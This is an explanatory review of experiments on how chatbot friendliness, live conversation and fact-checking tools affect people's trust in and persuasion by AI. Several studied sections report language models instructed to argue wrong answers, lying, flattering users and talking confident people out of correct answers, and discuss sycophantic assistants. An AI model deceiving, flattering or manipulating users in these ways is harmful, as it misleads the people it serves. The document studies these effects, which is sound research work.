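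Responding to what the other person has said is part of conversation, but it is harder to argue that greetings and small talk are. A pharmacist can answer a string of questions about a medicine without mentioning the weather, and a printed leaflet can open with a friendly greeting. Researchers can vary friendliness by itself, as several experiments with human-like wording have done.

The tailoring in the experiment was also mostly superficial. Aida could repeat a detail that a participant had mentioned, but the false claims were scripted. Sundar says in the interview that ChatGPT users who ask a specific question often mistake a generic answer for a specific one. If so, a scripted assistant is a reasonable model of a real chatbot. It is a poor model of how a chatbot responds to objections, because a real one might retract its claim or confidently defend it.

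In the same interview, Sundar's colleague Yongnam Jung describes a small set of focus groups. The participants, mostly from higher education, said being able to have a human conversation with ChatGPT increased their trust in it. They were still sceptical of what it told them because, unlike Wikipedia and Google, it gave no references. This suggests that people can warm to an assistant and still doubt its answers, although people in a focus group may want to sound more careful than they are. Liao and Sundar's participants seem to have let their warmth towards the assistant influence how they judged its answers.

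### Only false answers

Aida never gave an accurate answer in a chatty style. The experiment therefore can't show whether the style made people worse at telling accurate answers from false ones, as Chat B did in the invented example, or raised their trust in all answers equally, as Chat A did.

Liao and Sundar's proposed mechanism favours the pattern of Chat A. Believing that a machine is cold is a reason to doubt all of its advice, so losing that belief should make people more receptive to good advice as well as bad. The harm would then depend on how often the assistant is wrong. Small talk that makes people more willing to believe ginger treats cancer would also make them more willing to accept advice to have a lump examined.

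A difference between two groups also doesn't show that people believed the claims. On a 7-point scale, a rise from 2.0 to 2.3 would mean more trust in the chatty version even if nearly everyone rejected what it said. Век begins its report by saying that participants readily believed Aida's false statements, but a comparison of the two versions can't show that. Liao was more careful, telling McVerry that people trust the ginger claim more if a very conversational AI gives it.

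Some of the claims were absurd. If a friendly manner can make even those more credible, it could well do more for a subtle error, such as a slightly wrong dose, which most readers couldn't spot. But people may assume that an absurd claim in a product test is part of the test. No participant had to decide about a treatment, so the ratings are weak evidence of what somebody with cancer would do.

### Having a way to check and using it

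The second half of the experiment concerned the checking tool, a website where users could see whether evidence supported Aida's responses. McVerry explains that Liao and Sundar modelled it on how human fact-checkers work. The table shows the four versions and their results.

| Group | What participants could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | Nothing beyond the chat | Basis for comparison |
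| Cue only | See a sign about checking, but not check | Trust about the same |
| Required check | Click a button in order to continue | Lower credibility and trust |
| Optional check | Click the button or skip it | Lower among those who clicked |

Accounts of the cue differ, which affects what the result means. McVerry describes a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, while Век describes a "verify this information" button that did not work. The Turkish newspaper Sabah, in *Yapay zekanın samimi tavrı tehlikeli olabilir! Yanlış sağlık bilgilerine güveni artırıyor* (2026), also describes an option to verify that people saw but did not use. If the cue was a warning and had no effect, that counts against disclaimers. A button that invites checking might instead reassure people, because a company that offers to have its answers checked seems to have nothing to hide.

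The experiment was too small to show that the cue had no effect. Each of the four groups had about 120 people, so a comparison of two groups would detect a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations only about one time in three.

The result for the required check is the most reliable of the set, because who had to click was decided at random. It is also not very surprising, since every claim tested was false and checking meant finding out that Aida was wrong. The result does show that people accept a correction when they see one, rather than dismissing it. But a tool that called every answer false would have done just as well. A useful tool also has to raise trust in accurate answers, or at least not lower it. The study couldn't test this, because Aida gave people no accurate claims to check.

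Sundar calls the tool "a useful antidote to the conversational persuasiveness of GenAI". In the strict sense, this would mean that checking shrinks the credibility gap between the chatty Aida and the plain one. Suppose people rate a claim at 3.0 from the plain version and 3.3 from the chatty version, and checking lowers both ratings by a full point. The chatty version would still be 0.3 points ahead. According to the abstract, checking lowered the credibility of the information, which could happen whether or not the gap shrank.

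The tool and the small talk also seem to affect different beliefs. In their conference paper, Liao and Sundar reported that checking weakened the favourable half of the machine heuristic, along with what they call the "Magical AI heuristic". The chatty style had worked by making Aida seem less cold. A person who has checked an answer may therefore still find Aida just as pleasant but stop assuming that its answers are correct, which is probably enough in practice.

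### Who checks when they don't have to

Of the 122 people with an optional check, 61 clicked the button to use it. Allowing for chance, between about 41% and 59% of people would check under the same conditions. The share may well be lower in ordinary use, because these participants had the button right in front of them and were in a study about testing a new assistant. But someone with a worrying symptom has a better reason to check than a paid volunteer.

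If half of users check and checking affects everyone equally, an optional tool has at most about half the average effect of a required one. It may have even less effect on the users who most need it, because people chose whether to click, and those who did may have already doubted Aida. Their lower ratings would then partly reflect those earlier doubts.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) supports this suspicion. In this experiment, people answered questions with help from a warm or neutral chatbot and could also search the web, but they still relied on the chatbot too much. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing views of chatbots, such as how much they trusted them, and less on the answer itself. Some checked regardless of context, while others trusted the chatbot by default. The people who trust a chatbot most are therefore the least likely to use an optional check,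 and those who do use it may spend their effort on answers that were already right.

Checking also has to lead to the right answer. In Penn State's interview, Sundar advised users to compare ChatGPT's answer with a technology that is not a language model, such as classic Google search. But in the same experiment, people who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, while people who used traditional web search did not. This doesn't prove Sundar's advice wrong, because participants chose how to check, and those who asked another AI may have differed in skill or in the questions they found difficult. It does suggest that telling people to search for themselves helps less than showing them the result of a check, as Aida's tool did.

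Requiring a check for every answer would reach everyone, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that constant checking burdens users, while an interface that only signals that evidence exists may falsely reassure them. The same dilemma applies to source links inside an answer. A sensible compromise is to require checks only where a mistake could do serious harm. According to Век, Liao and Sundar do not object to a warm, friendly chatbot for writing a poem or a joke, but they want real checking built into tools that handle important information.

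*Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by another team that included Sundar. In it, 291 people in the United States saw news headlines in simulated social media posts, labelled as checked by either an AI system or human fact-checkers. They trusted the two about equally, but thought AI was good at spotting suspicious wording and humans were better at comparing evidence from several sources. Refuting the claim about ginger and chemotherapy takes evidence from clinical trials, so users might find a human check more convincing for that claim, even if an AI could do it faster and just as well.

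## A live conversation against a one-line recommendation

Liao and Sundar's participants rated what Aida told them but didn't have to act on it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance instead. In four experiments, people answered reasoning questions, consulted an adviser and then answered again. The main outcome is the persuasion rate, the share of people who end up choosing the answer the adviser argued for. In one experiment, some people got only a single line naming an answer, so comparing them with people who had a live conversation shows how much the conversation adds.

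The 30 questions covered physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Each had two possible answers, and in many the wrong one was tempting. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. Was the jar half full on day 5 or day 9? Another question was whether a bathtub filled to the brim will overflow when a block of ice floating in it melts. Students who tried the questions beforehand got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

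Participants answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. The researchers then picked five of the questions for each participant to discuss, one at a time, with an adviser, usually a language model. They told the adviser which answer to argue for, whether right or wrong, and allowed it to lie. After up to five minutes of messaging, the participant answered the question again.

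### Talking people out of a right answer

Experiment 3 had 420 participants, all psychology students at one American university. For the fifth and last question, the researchers chose the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). About half of the students chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which argued for the wrong answer. The others saw one line in which the assistant said the wrong answer was correct and gave no reason.

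The conversation persuaded 42% of students to give up their right answer, and the hint persuaded 17%. Confidence moved towards the wrong answer by 39 points in the conversations and by 20 points with the hints. The students had been nearly certain of their answers, and the researchers estimate that only about 3% of people this confident would have switched by chance, so even a one-line hint had an effect. The students had no money at stake, which may have made it easier to give in.

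### How people learned whom to trust

Before this last question, each student had discussed four others with the same adviser or seen its hints on them. The researchers randomly assigned each student an adviser that was either right on all four or wrong on all four. They also randomly chose which students received ground-truth feedback, meaning the correct answer after each round. The table shows the persuasion rate on the last question, where the adviser was always wrong.

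| Adviser's earlier record | Conversation | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, with feedback | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong, with feedback | 21% | 6% |
| Always right, no feedback | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong, no feedback | 48% | 16% |

Students who chatted and got feedback were about three times as likely to follow an adviser that had always been right as one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference (p = 0.351), and the adviser that had always been wrong was slightly more persuasive.

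Feedback showed students who had been right each time they and the adviser disagreed. In the four earlier rounds, each student had started with two right answers and two wrong ones, so an adviser that was always right disagreed only when the student was wrong. If the adviser was always wrong, the student had been right in every disagreement. The last question was another disagreement, so students with feedback had good reason to side with whoever had been right before.

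People can learn this rule from hints as well as from conversations. The planned analysis compared the odds of switching, meaning the number of people who switched divided by the number who didn't. A good record multiplied those odds by roughly 8 in conversation and 5 with hints, and the difference between these effects was not significant (p = 0.566). In percentage points, a good record seems to matter more in conversation, with a gap of 46 points against 19 for hints. The difference between conversation and hints just reached significance when measured by the change in confidence (p = 0.049). Jones and colleagues cautiously conclude that people had learned to treat the adviser's choice as a reliable sign of the right answer, and that conversation separately made any answer more persuasive.

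Feedback had already seemed important in Experiments 1 and 2, in which 123 and 128 students, respectively, all chatted with GPT-4.5. In these experiments, the last question was one the student felt unsure about, with an average confidence of just over 20%, and the adviser's answer was right about half the time.

| Adviser's earlier record | With feedback (Experiment 1) | No feedback (Experiment 2) |
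|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

About 40% of these students would have switched by chance because they were so unsure, but an adviser known to have been wrong four times out of four persuaded 61% of them. The conversations also didn't help students get the last question right. In Experiment 1, 51% had the right answer before talking to the adviser and 47% had it afterwards.

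In Experiment 2, the persuasion rate was high from the first round and showed no clear change after that. The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and grow more trusting as the adviser proved itself. They concluded instead that trust in language models starts high and is "lost rather than gained".

The evidence that trust falls only with feedback is good, but the claim that people don't gain trust is less convincing. In Experiments 1 and 2, the persuasion rate was already so high that it could hardly rise. It had more room to rise in Experiment 3 because students were sure of their answers. There, feedback on an adviser that was always right raised the persuasion rate in conversation from 38% to 67%, while feedback on one that was always wrong lowered it from 48% to 21%. People gained about as much trust as they lost. With about 50 people in each group, differences this large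 would rarely arise by chance.

### Why people didn't notice the errors themselves

People can sometimes judge an adviser without being told who was right. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people do this by using their confidence in their own answers. Someone who is certain of an answer can be equally certain that anyone who disagrees is wrong, and so trust that person less in future. This works only if people are usually right when they feel certain.

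In these experiments, the researchers chose the earlier questions so that half of each student's confident answers were wrong. A good adviser and a bad one each agreed with two confident answers and disagreed with two, so students could tell them apart only by the quality of their arguments. The failure to learn without feedback is therefore partly a result of the design. The finding probably applies better to people asking about a subject they misunderstand than to, for example, a nurse asking about a familiar drug.

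Because the questions had only two options, people also couldn't see how badly wrong the adviser was. Jones and colleagues contrast their results with an older experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, in which advisers estimated the dates of historical events and people could judge the advisers without feedback. An adviser who dates the signing of the US constitution to 1450 obviously knows little history, whereas picking day 5 instead of day 9 is a mistake that many sensible people make.

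Students in Experiment 2 had some sense of whether the adviser was wrong, but they followed it about equally either way. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how often it had been incorrect at 3.0 if it had always been right and 4.0 if it had always been wrong. In Experiment 1, students with feedback rated their willingness to follow the always-wrong adviser in real life at just 2.5 out of 7, shortly after most of them had followed it in the experiment. They thought it about equally likely that the adviser had been mistaken or had misled them on purpose.

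An experiment on everyday moral dilemmas found an even wider gap between ratings and behaviour. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, had 490 people in Britain ask a chatbot for advice on problems they chose. One version gave useful answers and the other absurd ones. When someone asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the absurd version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated this version far lower. Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice on a new dilemma, and it changed people's judgements just as much whichever version gave it.

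This seems to contradict the effect of track record in the experiments with feedback, but the absurd advice was easy to recognize, so people could see that the new advice was better and judge it separately. With the reasoning questions, right and wrong answers both came with plausible arguments, so people couldn't easily tell them apart, and a known record is most useful when people can't judge the next answer for themselves.

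### True answers gained more from conversation

The adviser was always wrong on the last question in Experiment 3, so that question could show only the harm from conversation. In the four earlier rounds, the adviser was right for some students and wrong for others. Jones and colleagues looked at the rounds without feedback in which it disagreed with the student. In conversation, it persuaded 81% of students when it argued for the true answer and 48% when it argued for the false one. Hints were no more persuasive for true answers (25%) than for false ones (32%).

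Conversation therefore raised reliance on wrong answers by 16 points and on right answers by 56. Although people relied more on both, they were also better at telling them apart. This differs from both chats in the invented example, where reliance rose evenly in Chat A and discernment fell in Chat B.

Suppose people and their adviser disagree 200 times, and each side is right in half of the cases. At these rates, conversation would correct 81 wrong answers and spoil 48 right ones, a net gain of 33. Hints would correct 25 and spoil 32, a net loss of 7. Conversation would correct more answers than it spoiled as long as the adviser was right in more than about 37% of disagreements. Many real chatbots would easily exceed that rate on questions like these, since they are more accurate on the subject than most of the people who ask.

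This is probably because a false claim is harder to defend than to state. To argue that the sourdough jar was half full on day 5, an adviser has to explain why a starter that doubles daily would take the next five days to double once. A student who sees only the hint "day 5" doesn't hear that bad explanation and can't question it. In about half of the conversations, people asked for evidence, requested an explanation or tested the adviser's logic.

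Across the four experiments, language models conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, but only once in 1,467 conversations about a true one. On the sourdough question, they conceded 54% of the time when they had to argue for day 5. When the model disagreed with someone, conceding cut its persuasion rate from 71% to 8%. Some of the advantage of true answers therefore comes from the model retracting its claim, rather than from people recognizing a bad argument. This is still a benefit of conversation, because the text on a page doesn't change when a reader objects.

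However, the gap between 81% and 48% probably overstates the advantage. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison before seeing the data. Every adviser in it was either always right or always wrong, so after the first round, students may have been responding partly to what they had already heard from the adviser. In the first round of Experiment 3, before the adviser had any record, the rates were 65% and 59%, which is no clear difference.

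However, Experiment 2 did show a gap in the first round, 88% to 54%. Across the first rounds of all four experiments, the figures were 82% for true answers and 60% for false ones, based on 290 conversations. A gap of about 20 points is therefore a better estimate for confident people, and nearly everyone was confident in those rounds.

The advantage of true answers almost disappears for people who are unsure. In a model combining data from all four experiments, the advantage is about 1 point for people who are 50% confident and 17 points for those who are 90% confident. People may need some grasp of a subject to spot a bad argument, although the students' own ratings of their knowledge of physics, logic and probability didn't predict how well they resisted persuasion. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat more resistant.

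People usually also have low confidence when they ask a chatbot for information, so true answers may have little advantage over false ones in ordinary use. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. The model was as good at strengthening belief in the theory as at weakening it. In an MIT Media Lab experiment in which nearly 600 people judged true and false headlines, an AI system's deceptive reasoning could be more persuasive than its accurate reasoning.

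### A language model against a human adviser

Experiment 4 kept the chat window but varied the adviser. Of the 263 American adults who made decisions online, some chatted with GPT-5 and others with another participant. The researchers told both kinds of adviser to argue for a particular answer. Everyone got feedback, and the adviser had been right in either all or half of the earlier rounds.

The language model's persuasion rate was 83%, compared with 65% for the human advisers. These figures include rounds in which the adviser supported the answer the person already had. The model's lead was larger where persuasion was harder. When the adviser disagreed in the first round, the rates were 83% for the model and 50% for the humans. On the last question, where the adviser always disagreed, the rates depended on the adviser's record.

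| Adviser's earlier record | Language model | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 90% | 51% |
| Right half the time | 55% | 45% |

A good record helped the model a great deal but hardly helped the human advisers. If people just followed whichever source had been right before, it should have helped both. Jones and colleagues suggest that the humans' explanations were the reason. Human advisers often had to defend an answer they didn't understand, and even when arguing for a true one, they made false statements 35% of the time, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One person argued correctly that a helium balloon moves forwards in an accelerating car, but said that helium makes it "defy gravity". Feedback would show that such an adviser had picked the right answer, but the explanation would suggest they had been lucky.

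This experiment is also a fairer test of whether people gain trust. The model's persuasion rate rose from 83% in the first round to 90% after a perfect record, which is not a significant increase. But more of the first-round answers were true, which made them easier to argue for. In a later analysis with a fairer mix of true and false answers, the rate rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041). A variant that used more of the data gave a less certain result (p = 0.098).

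In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and other skilled persuaders, and the AI systems reliably won. Length and speed seem to account for much of their lead. The AI and human persuaders sent about the same number of messages, but the AI messages were about four times as long, with a median of 237 characters against 56. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length.

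People may also rely on the model because they reasonably expect it to know more than a stranger. Although the instructions mentioned only "an advisor", 94% of the people who talked to GPT-5 recognized it as AI. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), students judged how much of a news article a human had written, and relied more on ChatGPT's advice than on their fellow students'. They also relied more on linguistic experts than on fellow students, which suggests that they were looking for expertise, whether from a person or an AI.

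How much more persuasive AI is than humans may depend on the model and the stakes. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for success and had people answer a quiz for rewards. In a follow-up with another model, they found that the model was more persuasive than the humans only when arguing for false answers.

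### Persuasion and flattery

To see what made advisers persuasive, Jones and colleagues had a language model label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations and checked a sample of its labels against those of human readers. Flattery, such as praising someone's "great logic", was the tactic most consistently linked to success. When a model disagreed with someone, the odds of persuading them were 1.55 times as high if it flattered them. Misleading statements were similarly linked to success, but the readers often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

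A model may praise someone's reasoning because that person is already starting to agree, so flattery doesn't necessarily cause persuasion. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at the model's opening message and controlled for whether the person had begun by disagreeing, asking a question or stating an answer. Flattery was then the only tactic that predicted success, and the odds of success were 2.49 times as high when the model used it. The model may still have responded to something else in the person's first message, such as hesitant wording.

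Flattery can't explain most of the persuasion. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in only 8%, yet GPT-5 won 83% of its disagreements in the first round.

Experiments that randomly vary a model's manner give mixed support for the idea that flattery increases trust. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that sycophantic replies, which flatter people or tell them what they want to hear, increased trust in the model's ability and integrity. Similarly, in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people who discussed their opinions with a deliberately objective assistant rated their trust in it at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version.

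Trusting a flattering AI more doesn't necessarily make people easier for it to persuade. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make economic and social decisions, some after chatting with an AI system. The ordinary version favoured arguments for what people were already inclined to do, but it still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. A more flattering and agreeable version brought them together less. The researchers found no evidence that flattery makes criticism easier to accept, which it would need to do in the reasoning experiments. But the flattering version also gave people fewer opposing arguments, so flattery combined with firm disagreement still needs to be tested separately.

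### Was it the conversation?

The 25-point gap between conversation and hint cannot be attributed to the dialogue format alone. The hint gave no reasons, while the adviser in the chat could explain its answer and respond to objections. Either the arguments or the interaction could have persuaded students.

Comparing the human advisers with the hints suggests that interaction alone doesn't make advice much more persuasive. In the first four rounds, people's confidence moved towards the adviser's answer by an average of 23 points in conversations with a language model without feedback, 13 points in conversations with a human, and 9 points with a one-line hint. Talking to a human was just as interactive as talking to a model, but it moved confidence only slightly more than a hint did. The comparison is rough because the human advisers and the hints come from different experiments with different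 participants.

Longer conversations did not persuade more people, as they might have if interaction were the main cause. In Experiments 3 and 4 the number of messages was unrelated to the persuasion rate, and in Experiment 2 each additional message was associated with slightly less persuasion. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no link between time spent chatting and how far people's choices converged. This is only weak evidence against interaction as the main cause, because participants could end the conversation early, and those who were persuaded quickly had less reason to continue than those with doubts.

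Giving reasons doesn't always make advice more persuasive, either. In another of their experiments, Landes and colleagues had a chatbot recommend the selfish option in a moral dilemma, such as selling a laptop online for a better price after promising to sell it to an uncle. Some people got good reasons for the recommendation, while others got no reasons, only a restatement of the dilemma to match the length. The two versions were about equally persuasive. Absurd reasons, for instance that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated, pushed people toward the unselfish option. The researchers concluded that people follow advice that seems good enough, without weighing its reasons closely.

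Reasons probably matter more for the physics questions. Most people already know why they might keep a promise or take the extra money, but few can explain how melting ice affects the water level in a bath. The bare recommendation about the laptop was also a full paragraph, while the hint in Experiment 3 was a single line that may have looked careless.

The two groups in Experiment 3 were also told different things about their source. The hint was attributed to "an experimental AI assistant", while the students who chatted were told only about "an advisor". The AI label probably did little to make people less willing to follow the hint. When Landes and colleagues attributed the same moral advice to ChatGPT or to a philosopher, people trusted the philosopher more but followed both equally. The word "experimental" could have had a larger effect, because it suggests the assistant may not work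 properly.

Ordinary chatbots also aren't usually instructed to win an argument. The model's instructions in Experiment 1 were to build rapport, never change the answer it was arguing for, and lie if that helped. When models had to defend a false answer, they made false statements in 94% of conversations. A chatbot that makes an accidental error would be more likely to correct it when someone objects, so these experiments probably overstate how often people would keep following such errors.

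Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, left out the instruction to persuade. People decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity after chatting with GPT-5.5, chatting with another person or getting no advice. They rated the model as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, and it wrote about eight times as many words. Yet average donations did not differ significantly, at £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

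This doesn't show that people ignored the model. When the model and the human advisers suggested an amount, both recommended about £36 on average, so following either would have led to similar donations. The model also explicitly or implicitly approved of what people wanted to do in 87% of the chats. An adviser that mostly agrees with people has few chances to change their minds, however much they trust it. The reasoning experiments, by contrast, had a disagreement built into every question.

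The results also come from two models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and newer ones may produce better arguments or more concessions. Jones and colleagues collected the new answers right after the conversation, so some people may have changed their minds back later. But the main uncertainty about format is whether people were responding to the arguments or to the exchange itself. Giving some people the same arguments in a written message, with no chance to reply, would help separate the two.

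## Conversations against written messages that argue the same case

Jones and colleagues compared a live conversation with a one-line hint that contained no arguments. Other researchers have made a fairer comparison by giving some people a written message that argues the same case as the conversation. Most measured how much people's beliefs or intentions changed, rather than how much they trusted the AI.

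Belief change is only indirect evidence about trust. Suppose someone doubts the moon landings because the flag in the photographs seems to wave, and a chatbot replies that a horizontal rod along the top edge held the flag out. The doubter can see without help that a rod would explain the picture, but has to take the chatbot's word that there was one. Conversation raises trust if it makes people more willing to take the chatbot's word for claims like that.

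But a conversation may also contain more arguments, or more relevant ones. If people accept half of the arguments an AI gives them, they will accept two from a written message with four and four from a conversation with eight. The conversation will probably change their beliefs more, even though they trust each argument no more than they would in a written message.

Persuasion can also change without a clear change in trust. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a warm manner or tailored wording, each used alone, made an assistant less persuasive but did not significantly affect how much people trusted it.

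One small experiment measured trust directly. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented the same five arguments for recycling or public transport as an essay, a chat or a text-based game. On a 5-point scale, people rated their trust in the information at 3.64 after the chat and 3.50 after the essay. With only 14 people in each of these two groups, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The chat had a clearer effect on opinions, with 79% of people saying the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% after the essay.

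### Political opinions and conspiracy theories

The largest comparison of conversations and written messages is in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Language models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the model made its case. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. In two of the experiments, some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of having a conversation.

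A written message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points compared with a control group, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.94 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and the conversation moved them 3.60 points more. With both models, the opinions of people who only read a message moved about two-thirds as far as those of people who had a conversation.

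A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. That effect is measured against people who had no persuasive conversation, so it doesn't show whether the conversation was still more persuasive than the written message.

The sample was so large that chance can't explain the conversation's larger effect. But most people can read a 200-word message in about a minute, so those who had a conversation also spent much longer on the issue and probably saw more arguments.

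*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither of two kinds of conversation with GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than a generic written message. In two experiments with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on the role of teachers' personal politics in the classroom. Some people read a single message, and others had a six-turn conversation. In some conversations the model argued directly, and in others it used motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change. Every version moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points.

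The British and American results can be reconciled. In the British experiments, conversation had about a 50% larger effect than a written message. If the same were true of a message that moved opinions by 3 points, conversation would add only 1.5 points. The American experiments by Argyle and colleagues could easily have missed that, because they could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more. Argyle and colleagues also checked that the different versions made similar arguments, so conversation had less chance to be more persuasive by including additional ones.

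A third comparison involves conspiracy theories. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), 903 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-5.2 then argued against the theory, either in a conversation or in a single message written for that person. A control group chatted with the AI about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

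Compared with the control group, the conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points out of 100 and the single message lowered it by 10.3, about 79% as much. The 95% interval for that percentage runs from 58% to 101%, so the conversation may have added a lot or nothing (p = 0.081). The dropout rate was 5.1% for the conversation and 0.8% for the message. If dropouts count as people who didn't change their minds, the difference between the two effects shrinks from 2.9 points to 2.2.

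People in this experiment wrote down their reasons beforehand, so the single message could address those reasons. It therefore had one of the main advantages of a conversation without any back-and-forth.

### Cancer screening

A randomised health trial found even less benefit from dialogue. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) studied 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for bowel cancer. One group read expert-written patient material from a medical journal. A second read a single message from GPT-4.1, tailored to details such as age and gender. A third chatted with GPT-4.1, which had been told to use motivational interviewing. The control group read an unrelated short story.

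Everyone had to spend at least three minutes on their version. Before and after, they rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they intended to have a stool test within a year, and gave a separate rating for a colonoscopy in the same period.

Compared with the control group, the chatbot raised people's intention to have a stool test by 13.8 points, the single AI message by 12.9 and the expert material by 7.5. Dialogue therefore added about 0.9 points over the single message, although people spent three minutes longer on it. For colonoscopy, the chatbot scored about 1.3 points lower than the single message, and neither did better than the expert material.

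The trial doesn't prove that the two AI versions work equally well. For the stool test, the 90% interval for the difference runs from 3.1 points in favour of the message to 4.8 points in favour of the chatbot, so the chatbot could still be ahead by about 3 points, as in the British political experiments. For colonoscopy, the upper end of the interval is 1.9 points in favour of the chatbot, so a 3-point lead is unlikely.

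The design may also have hidden some benefit of dialogue. The researchers told only the chatbot group that they were dealing with AI, which may have made some participants in that group more sceptical. The conversations were also rather one-sided, with the chatbot writing 1,226 words on average and the participant 88. The chatbot taught people something in 65% of its turns but asked about their feelings in only 22%, so a better interviewer might have had more effect.

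When people explained why the chatbot had convinced them, they most often mentioned its human-like interaction (26 people), followed by the accuracy and quality of its information (22 people). Yet a written message with no interaction worked about as well. People may be wrong about what persuaded them, or the message may have persuaded people in other ways. Those who found the message convincing mostly said it had motivated or reassured them.

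Two clinicians checked a sample of 100 AI texts from the trial and found all of them accurate, so the results apply only to accurate advice. The researchers measured whether people intended to have a test and didn't follow up to see who had one.

### What a meta-analysis of models and humans can show

Combining studies in a meta-analysis should help when single experiments are too small. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. They found no significant difference between single messages and interactive formats (p = 0.525). They say they compared eight estimates with four, but their table of studies lists seven and five.

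Each estimate in the meta-analysis measures how much more persuasive a model was than a human, so the result doesn't show whether conversation is more persuasive than a written message. Suppose models and humans both move opinions by 6 points with a written message and by 9 points in conversation. The model's advantage is zero in both formats, so the meta-analysis would find no difference between them, even though conversation was 50% more persuasive for both. It would detect a benefit of conversation only if models gained more from it than humans did.

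Even for that narrower question, 12 estimates are very few. The 95% interval means that the models' advantage could be up to 0.20 standard deviations larger in conversation or up to 0.10 larger with single messages. When Hölbling and colleagues also accounted for the model and the topic, the advantage was 0.49 standard deviations larger in conversation, a large and significant difference. But this analysis estimates six numbers from 12 data points. All the health studies used single messages and all the studies with Claude models used conversations, so the analysis can hardly separate the effect of the format from the effects of the topic and the model. The researchers warn that the result may reflect overfitting, in which an analysis picks up accidental patterns in a small set of studies.

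### Facts and rapport

If a written message has most of the effect of a conversation, that effect probably comes mostly from the arguments. The first experiment in *Just the Facts* tested this by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. GPT-4 argued against conspiracy theories that 1,290 Americans believed, and the table shows how far their belief fell on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
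|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 10.9 |
| People knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI had instructions to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| AI had instructions to avoid evidence and reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version, in which the AI argued without evidence, was clearly less effective than the ordinary one. The AI instead used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, such as asking people to think about the victims of the September 11 attacks. It built about as much rapport as in the ordinary version, but belief fell only about a third as far. When instructed to inform, the AI built much less rapport but was about as effective as in the ordinary version. This is good evidence that the AI does not persuade people mainly by being friendly and understanding.

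Rapport could still have a smaller effect, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, over half of the ordinary effect. The last version left out specific facts, sources and logical arguments all at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

Hackenburg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about politics. They gave models one of eight persuasion strategies, and the most successful was to provide a lot of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening, both did worse than this basic instruction.

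Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive in conversation than in a written message, and at that rate it would take about ten extra claims to produce the difference. The average conversation across all the models and instructions contained only 5.6 claims. Unless GPT-4o made far more claims than average, the number of claims doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

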